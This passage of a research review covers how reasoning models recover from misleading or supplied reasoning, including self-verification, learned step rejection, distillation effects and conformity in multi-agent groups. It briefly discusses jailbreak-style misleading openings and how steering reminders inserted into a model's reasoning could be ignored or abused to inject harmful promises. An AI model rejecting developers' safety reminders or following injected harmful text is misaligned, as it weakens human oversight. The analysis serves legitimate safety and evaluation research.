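Recovery improved at least as much in coding as in mathematics, although the training was in mathematics. Guidability fell slightly in coding and hardly changed in mathematics, where it was already so low that it could not have fallen much. These figures also don't cover easier cases, in which a small hint would be enough.

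Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good recovery, however. AM-Thinking-32B recovered poorly even though it had been trained this way on 54,000 mathematics and coding questions. Across all 15 published models, Li and Goyal found no consistent advantage for those trained with reinforcement learning. This may be because a strong model fails less often on its training problems and so gets less practice at recovering.

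### Small, carefully selected training sets

Some developers fine-tune on a few hundred excellent solutions instead of many thousands of ordinary ones. LIMO-32B, another model that seldom recovered from distractions, had learned from only 817 examples. To find out whether the small training set was to blame, Li and Goyal trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on four sets:

- about 8,000 mathematics solutions of mixed quality
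- those solutions together with the LIMO examples
- the LIMO examples alone
- 600 difficult problems with long solutions

Training on the small sets made recovery unpredictable, though not always worse. Checkpoints from the same training run could have similar test scores but very different recovery rates. With the larger sets, recovery varied little between checkpoints with similar scores. Adding the LIMO examples to the larger set did no visible harm, so the small number of examples seems to matter more than their content.

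A developer who trains on so little data should measure recovery for several saved versions before choosing one. The version with the best test score could, by chance, be one that recovers badly.

### Training a model to judge its own solutions

Another approach rewards the model for judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters write eight solutions to each mathematics problem. A program marked each solution by comparing its answer with the known one. Each model then judged whether one of its own solutions was correct, and it earned a reward only for judging correctly, not for solving the problem.

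Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that approved or rejected everything would be right only half the time. The batches excluded problems on which every attempt had failed, because a model can learn little from judging solutions to problems far beyond its ability.

The trained models also became better at judging solutions by another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

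| Model | Before training | Trained to solve problems | Trained to judge solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training in judgement was far more effective than training in problem solving for the smallest model, but the difference was less than one point for the largest. If that pattern continues, larger models may gain little from training in judgement beyond what ordinary reinforcement learning gives them, though three model sizes are too few to tell.

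The verdicts also don't show separately how the models would treat good and bad help. A model could score 69.5% by approving nearly every right solution and missing many wrong ones, or by catching nearly every wrong solution and rejecting many right ones.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to supplied reasoning. They collected chains of thought for 1,545 mathematics problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as flawed partial solutions of various lengths, which each model then had to continue. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the original model, while the model trained to solve problems did only slightly better.

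This suggests that practice at judging finished solutions also helps a model repair unfinished ones. But without a comparison on correct partial solutions, we can't tell whether the model recognised the mistakes or just became more likely to start over. Some of the gain could also come from problems that the original model couldn't solve even without a planted mistake.

Surprisingly, the models trained to judge became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. Their average scores were 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained to solve. They also wrote less, and the largest used only about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart. Chen and colleagues think that the models stopped making empty checks. That would be welcome, since one drawback of making a model more careful is that it gets used to rechecking everything.

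Alternating between training in problem solving and training in judgement gave higher average accuracy than training in problem solving alone at all three model sizes, and reached 40.3% for the largest model. Mixing both into every training step was less effective. A developer could therefore add practice in judgement to an existing training programme without losing accuracy, although it requires extra computation.

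### Training a model to reject its own bad steps

Unlike the methods above, which change the model itself, *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (October 2026) leaves the model's original weights unchanged. It trains a small set of extra weights for the same model to accept or reject each new step before it joins the chain. The system turns on these weights only to judge a step.

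Training the add-on requires examples of harmful steps. The researchers define the value of a partial chain as

V(q, p) = the probability that the model answers question q correctly when it continues from partial chain p.

The value at each step can be estimated by letting the model finish the chain from that point many times. Most single-step drops in value are too small to detect, so labeling a step as bad when the value drops after it is unreliable. In one chain, the value fell from 0.891 to 0.188, although no single step showed a statistically clear drop. The average change was about 0.05 per step, and detecting that would take roughly 1,600 continuations from before the step and 1,600 from after it.

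The researchers therefore compare each partial chain with the bare question. They look for the first step after which

V(q, p) ≤ (1 − τ) × V(q),

where V(q) is the chance of success from the question alone and τ is the loss they tolerate. If V(q) is 0.9 and τ is 0.3, the first step that clearly brings the value to 0.63 or lower counts as bad. Earlier steps count as good if they are clearly above the limit.

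They leave out all later steps, which may do no harm themselves and merely follow a bad one, as 5 + 7 = 12 does in the apple problem. When they labelled these later steps as bad too, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B with the add-on fell from 64.6% to 57.1%.

The add-on also learns to compare steps the model could write at the same point. Otherwise it could do well in training by recognising difficult problems, which wouldn't help it choose between steps. A last round of reinforcement learning adjusts its decisions to improve the model's final answers.

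When the add-on rejects a step, the model writes a new one from the same point. It can try up to eight times per step, and the system allows 12 rejections per problem. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five sets of competition mathematics problems, and token use relative to writing one ordinary chain.

| Model | One chain | With learned rejection | With random rejection | Majority vote of eight chains | Tokens with learned rejection |
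|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5 | 64.6 | 54.5 | 62.4 | 1.21 times |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1 | 30.5 | 20.9 | 30.2 | 1.40 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7 | 66.8 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 1.28 times |

Learned rejection raised accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 points. A vote among eight chains gave similar results but used more than seven times as many tokens as a single chain. Rejecting steps at random didn't help the first model and harmed the second, so their gains came from rejecting the right steps. Random rejection raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 3.6 points, which suggests that part of that model's improvement came from trying again.

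The model wrote all the steps that the add-on judged. If a supplied step is already in the chain, the add-on can only judge the steps after it. A developer could instead submit the supplied step as a candidate and have the model write a replacement if the add-on rejects it. But the add-on may be less accurate on text in an unfamiliar style.

V measures whether this particular model can finish the problem from a given point, which is different from whether the step is correct. A correct step would lower the value, and could count as bad, if it led the model into a method it handles badly, while a wrong step that the model reliably repairs would count as good. This standard is sensible when only the final answer matters, but a developer shouldn't present these verdicts to a student or another model as judgements of whether each step is true.

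### Comparing the methods

| Method | What training requires | Evidence of transfer | Effect on accepting correct help |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Harmful and harmless requests, misleading openings for both, and judges of final replies | From requests with openings to jailbreaks without them | Not measured |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Problems with answers that a program can check | From mathematics to distractions in coding, in two published models | Guidability up 8.3% to 8.7% in Li and Goyal's own experiment, and roughly unchanged or slightly lower in the published models |
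| Training to judge solutions | Problems with checkable answers, and the model's own right and wrong solutions | From its own solutions to another model's, and to continuing faulty partial solutions, all in mathematics | Not measured separately |
| Learned step rejection | Problems with checkable answers, and many continuations from each partial chain | To five sets of competition problems outside its training set, all in mathematics | Not measured |

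RECAP has the strongest results against misleading text in the model's own thinking, with only 5,000 training prompts. It is easiest to apply where a wrong direction is easy to describe. In safety, a developer can produce misleading openings by having a careless model answer harmful requests and an over-cautious one answer harmless requests. Mathematics is harder because a problem has no single opposite of the right approach. The model's own failed attempts would be a natural source of openings, as they are for training in judgement, but the model might need separate practice with mistakes in another model's style.

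Ordinary reinforcement learning is the obvious starting point for a developer who has only problems and answers. It is also the only method here that has been directly tested for whether the model can still use help. Practice in judging solutions is easy to add to the same training. Learned rejection suits a developer who can control how the model generates text but doesn't want to alter the model itself, for instance because it already works well in other respects.

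None of these training experiments used a model with more than about 20 billion parameters. The newest closed models have probably gone through far more reinforcement learning, and outsiders can neither train them in these ways nor insert openings into their hidden reasoning. Their developers could test them with both correct and misleading openings, and would need to do so before and after training to know whether a model had become better at telling the two apart or just rejected more of both.

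## Changing one model without harming others

Making one model more careful with supplied reasoning can hurt other models in three ways. A developer may apply the same prompt or training recipe to a model that needs a different one. Developers may also use the changed model to train student models. Finally, the changed model may stop accepting correct help from the models it works with, which can make the group less accurate.

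No study seems to have changed how readily one model follows supplied reasoning and then measured the effect on every model around it. The available experiments each cover part of the question, mostly with open-weight models.

### Giving every model the same fix

Without any intervention, the 23 models that Hussain and Nielbo tested differed widely in how often they adopted wrong answers from others. When four assistants gave the same wrong answer on MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat switched to it on 1.8% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat switched on 83.7%. An instruction to stand firm can hardly improve Yi's resistance on such questions, but it could make Yi reject correct answers.

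How easily a model yielded was unrelated to its size, which ranged from 2.4 to 70 billion parameters used per token. Models that scored higher on MMLU yielded less to wrong answers (a correlation of −0.64), but they also accepted fewer correct ones.

A model that keeps its answers on one kind of task may abandon them on another. Yi was the steadiest model on GPQA, yet it gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA. Soffer and colleagues found that models tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for them. A developer therefore needs to measure each model's compliance on the task it will do.

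The table gives the number of models, out of 23, whose resistance fell under each of Hussain and Nielbo's immediate-answer methods.

| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Empowered Persona | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Question Distillation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reflection | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A developer who saw only the averages would miss these failures. Empowered Persona, for example, clearly raised average resistance on MMLU but lowered it in eight models. The counts include decreases of any size, so some may be due to chance.

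A model may also ignore the fix. Hussain and Nielbo told OLMo-2-32B to reason first, but their prompt also told it to give only the option letter, and it did that without writing any reasoning. Reading a few outputs would have revealed this, but the scores alone might not have.

### When a fix is worth its cost

In the earlier formula for overall accuracy, a was the model's accuracy alone and q the share of supplied answers that are right. By the same formula, a fix that raises resistance and lowers receptivity by different amounts helps if

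(1 − q) × a × (gain in resistance) > q × (1 − a) × (loss in receptivity).

The two sides are equal when

q = (a × gain) / (a × gain + (1 − a) × loss).

On MMLU, Reflection raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. For a model that is right 75% of the time, Reflection helps as long as fewer than about 61% of the supplied answers are right, a break-even point of 5.9 / (5.9 + 3.8). For a model that is right 40% of the time, the break-even point is about 26%.

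Suppose these two models work together, and each reads the other's answer before giving its own. The next table gives estimates of their accuracy (%), based on average resistance and receptivity on MMLU. Average resistance was 74.9% without an instruction and 82.8% with Reflection, while average receptivity was 59.6% without an instruction and 44.3% with Reflection.

| Model | Alone | After reading the other's answer | After reading it, with Reflection |
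|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 75 | 70 | 72 |
| Weaker | 40 | 64 | 58 |

Adding Reflection to both prompts would raise the stronger model's score by 2 points and lower the weaker model's by 6, so the developer should add it only to the stronger model's prompt. Not showing the stronger model the weaker model's answers at all would be even better, since it scores 75% without them.

These calculations assume that the two models' mistakes are independent. But models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the source will be right less often on questions the receiving model gets wrong. A tester can avoid this assumption by measuring the source's accuracy separately on the questions the receiving model gets right and on those it gets wrong. The first accuracy replaces q on the left of the inequality, and the second replaces q on the right.

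The calculations also apply the same average effects to both models, although the effects varied widely. If Reflection raised a firm model's resistance by only 1 point and still lowered its receptivity by 15.3 points, the break-even point at 75% accuracy would fall from 0.61 to 0.16. The averages are uncertain too. At 75% accuracy, the break-even point is 0.41 if we combine the worst ends of their 95% intervals and 0.75 if we combine the best ends.

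The low figure for the weaker model doesn't depend on using effects from MMLU, where most models scored well above 40%. Reflection's effects on GPQA, where the models averaged 36.9% alone, give a break-even point of 0.23. A developer whose model reads one long chain of reasoning should still measure the effects again, since these were measured mostly with bare answers.

### When the changed model becomes a teacher

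Distillation can pass a teacher's weakness on to students whose developers never tested for it. Li and Goyal examined this with three teachers, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. All three had similar scores on ordinary mathematics tests, but AM-Thinking-32B recovers from distractions far less often than the other two.

The researchers trained the same base models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on each teacher's solutions, using only those that reached the right answer. After about 300 training steps, the students of AM-Thinking recovered significantly less often than the students of the other two teachers. Their ordinary test scores and guidability were similar, so neither measure would have revealed the problem. Students with 7 billion parameters showed the same gap in recovery.

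Removing wrong solutions from the training data is therefore not enough to keep students from inheriting a teacher's weakness. Li and Goyal attribute the weakness to the teacher's style of reasoning but didn't identify which features of that style cause it. Reinforcement learning later closed the gap.

A student can still recover better than its teacher. Qwen3-1.7B recovered much better than Qwen3-32B, one of its teachers, and OpenThinker3-1.5B recovered in 95.2% of cases, more often than its teacher, QwQ-32B. A teacher's score therefore doesn't predict its students' scores well, and comparing students that started from the same base model is more informative.

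Nobody seems to have made this comparison for one teacher before and after a fix. If the fix trains the teacher to return to the question after a bad start, its solutions may give students more examples of this to copy. If it trains the teacher to doubt everything, students may copy that too, and a filter for correct answers would not remove it. A prompt-only fix can reach students only if the prompt is in place when the teacher writes the training examples.

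A developer can test how changing a teacher model affects its students by training two small students on the same problems, one on the old teacher's outputs and one on the new teacher's. The developer can then compare the students' recovery and guidability.

### What other models gain from a chain of reasoning

What a more suspicious model might lose depends on what models take from each other's reasoning, which Cheng and colleagues studied in their small open-weight models. When the models had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came only after the supplied chain had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, most first successes came before the chain stated it.

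The researchers examined 494 partial reasoning chains that had led to success before the answer appeared. The useful part was an approach, such as a good equation or a way to split the problem into cases, in 47.6% of them and a concrete intermediate result in 47.4%. The rest were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

Most checking methods work better on intermediate results than on approaches. A program can confirm that 5 + 3 = 8, but not that splitting a problem into cases is a good idea. A model that accepted only what it could verify might therefore lose about half of this help.

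In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) replaced one model's thinking with another's and had the receiving model answer 100 questions, each asking for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. They first removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five open-weight models, with the answering model in columns and the source of the reasoning in rows.

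| Reasoning from | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ 32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO 32B | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

GPT-OSS-20B lost nearly half its accuracy when given reasoning from the smallest model, while the two smallest models became much more accurate when given reasoning from the larger ones. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little. Even so, equally low compliance with supplied reasoning in every model would protect GPT-OSS from the small models' reasoning but deprive the small models of the benefit of GPT-OSS's.

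Shared reasoning also raised the models' agreement from 25% to as much as 66%. Some of this was agreement on the same wrong answer.

Pal and colleagues then changed the source of the reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models on the clinical questions and gave those models' reasoning to the five models in the table.

| Source | Its own accuracy, before and after training | Accuracy of the five models that read its reasoning | Agreement among those five |
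|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 18% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% → 45% | 25% → 44% | 25% → 46% |

Training the Llama model made its readers more accurate. Training the other model made its readers agree with each other far more often, but did not make them more accurate. A change that improves one model can therefore make its reasoning more influential without making that reasoning more useful to others.

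This is a problem for any system that treats agreement as a sign of correctness. To save money, Cheng and colleagues propose having several small models read a strong model's reasoning as it grows, and stopping the strong model once they agree. When four small models had to answer immediately on competition mathematics, stopping at their first agreement gave accuracy 11.9 points below the strong model's own score. Waiting until they agreed on the same answer at two consecutive points avoided the loss and still cut the strong model's reasoning by 18%. But Cheng and colleagues warn that the small models can all agree on a wrong answer.

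### Changing one member of a group

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) comes closest to testing a whole group of models. It uses dialogues between models to teach them when to accept a partner's argument and when to reject it. Models trained to do only one of these did poorly at the other.

The paper then paired stronger and weaker models in debates on trivia and common-sense questions. Without the balanced training, a pair's accuracy could match either the stronger or the weaker model's, depending on which model presented its answer first. After the training, the stronger model consistently raised the weaker one's performance. This is good evidence for training on both errors, although the models are old and debated short questions rather than long chains of reasoning.

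Newer closed models also differ in how they respond to a group. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-5-mini corrected a wrong consensus in 34.4% and 30.0% of cases. The weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so in 3.6% in one mixed team.

Adding a stronger model to a group doesn't always help the others. In the same debates, gpt-5-mini's teammates corrected themselves less often (80%) than those of the weaker gpt-4.1-mini (93%), even though gpt-5-mini supplied better reasoning. The paper's explanation is that weaker models can't judge the quality of what they read. Part of the difference may come from who the teammates were, since gpt-5-mini's own corrections don't count towards its teammates' rate.

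A model's influence on the group also depends on its position. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups in which a central model exchanges views with others at the edge. The central model's ability largely determined the group's reliability, even when a model at the edge was stronger. When models had more connections and gave their own views less weight, the groups made more high-confidence errors.

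A strong central model that reads weaker models' work should therefore follow that work less readily than the weaker models follow its own. If a peripheral model is stronger than the central one, a central model that defers too little will benefit too little from the stronger model's help.

### Steering a model with inserted text

Developers sometimes want a model to adopt text that it didn't write. While a reasoning model is running, a program can insert a sentence into its chain of thought, such as a reminder to consider what is ethically right, and let it continue. The program can insert the reminder at random points or wait for a worrying phrase and replace it. Insertions give the developer several chances to correct the model as it reasons, whereas a prompt sets its direction only at the start.

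This only works if the model follows the inserted text. A model that has learned to reject outside steps may also reject the reminder, so by making the model more careful, the developer could lose a way to control it.

The risk probably depends on what the model's training rewarded. RECAP rewards safe and helpful replies, so a model trained with it has no obvious reason to resist a reminder to be safe. A reminder to stop using a certain tool is more likely to fail, because the model may see nothing wrong with the tool. RECAP's tests used only misleading openings, so they don't show how a model would respond to either reminder.

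Keeping the model easy to steer isn't a safe alternative, because anyone who can insert a reminder can also insert a promise to help with a harmful request. A developer who relies on insertions could include useful ones in training alongside the misleading ones, then measure whether the useful ones still work.

### A release procedure

The evidence supports changing one model at a time and testing it in its role before testing the group:

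1. List which models supply reasoning to which others. For each such pair, measure the receiving model's accuracy alone and the source's accuracy on the questions the receiver gets right and on those it gets wrong.
2. Choose how readily each model should follow each source, using the break-even calculation as a first estimate. If the receiver is usually better than its source, also try leaving out the supplied reasoning.
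3. Measure the changed model's resistance and receptivity on the task it will do, with reasoning of the same kind and length as it will receive.
4. Check any reminders that developers insert into its thinking. If the model will teach others, train small students on its old and new outputs.
5. Run the whole group with the old and new versions of the model on the same tasks, several times and with the models in different orders. Record the group's accuracy, each member's accuracy, the cost, and how often all members agree on a wrong answer.

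The individual tests need a fair number of questions. If resistance is about 75%, a test on 300 questions has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A model that is right 40% of the time has to attempt about 750 questions to get the 300 correct answers needed for that test.

The developer can borrow from existing designs to test how a model fits its role. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) uses two versions of each scenario to test how senior agents use material from subordinates. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests comparing how often a model criticises others' work when it is alone and when it is in a group, and checking whether it applies the same standards to its peers' work as to outside material.

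The group test should include sources that disagree, some right and some wrong. *CONCAT* (2026) notes that studies of conformity have mostly used unanimous groups or carefully arranged opposition, which are simpler than what occurs in practice.

The developer should also try different combinations of settings, because the best setting for one model may depend on the others. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) prompted each model in a debate to adopt one of eight levels of agreeableness, then compared the group's accuracy across the combinations. Two debaters with eight levels each already make 64 combinations, so a larger group will need fewer levels.

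If every individual test improves but the group's answers get worse, the developer should not release the change for that group, because its users depend on the group's final answer.
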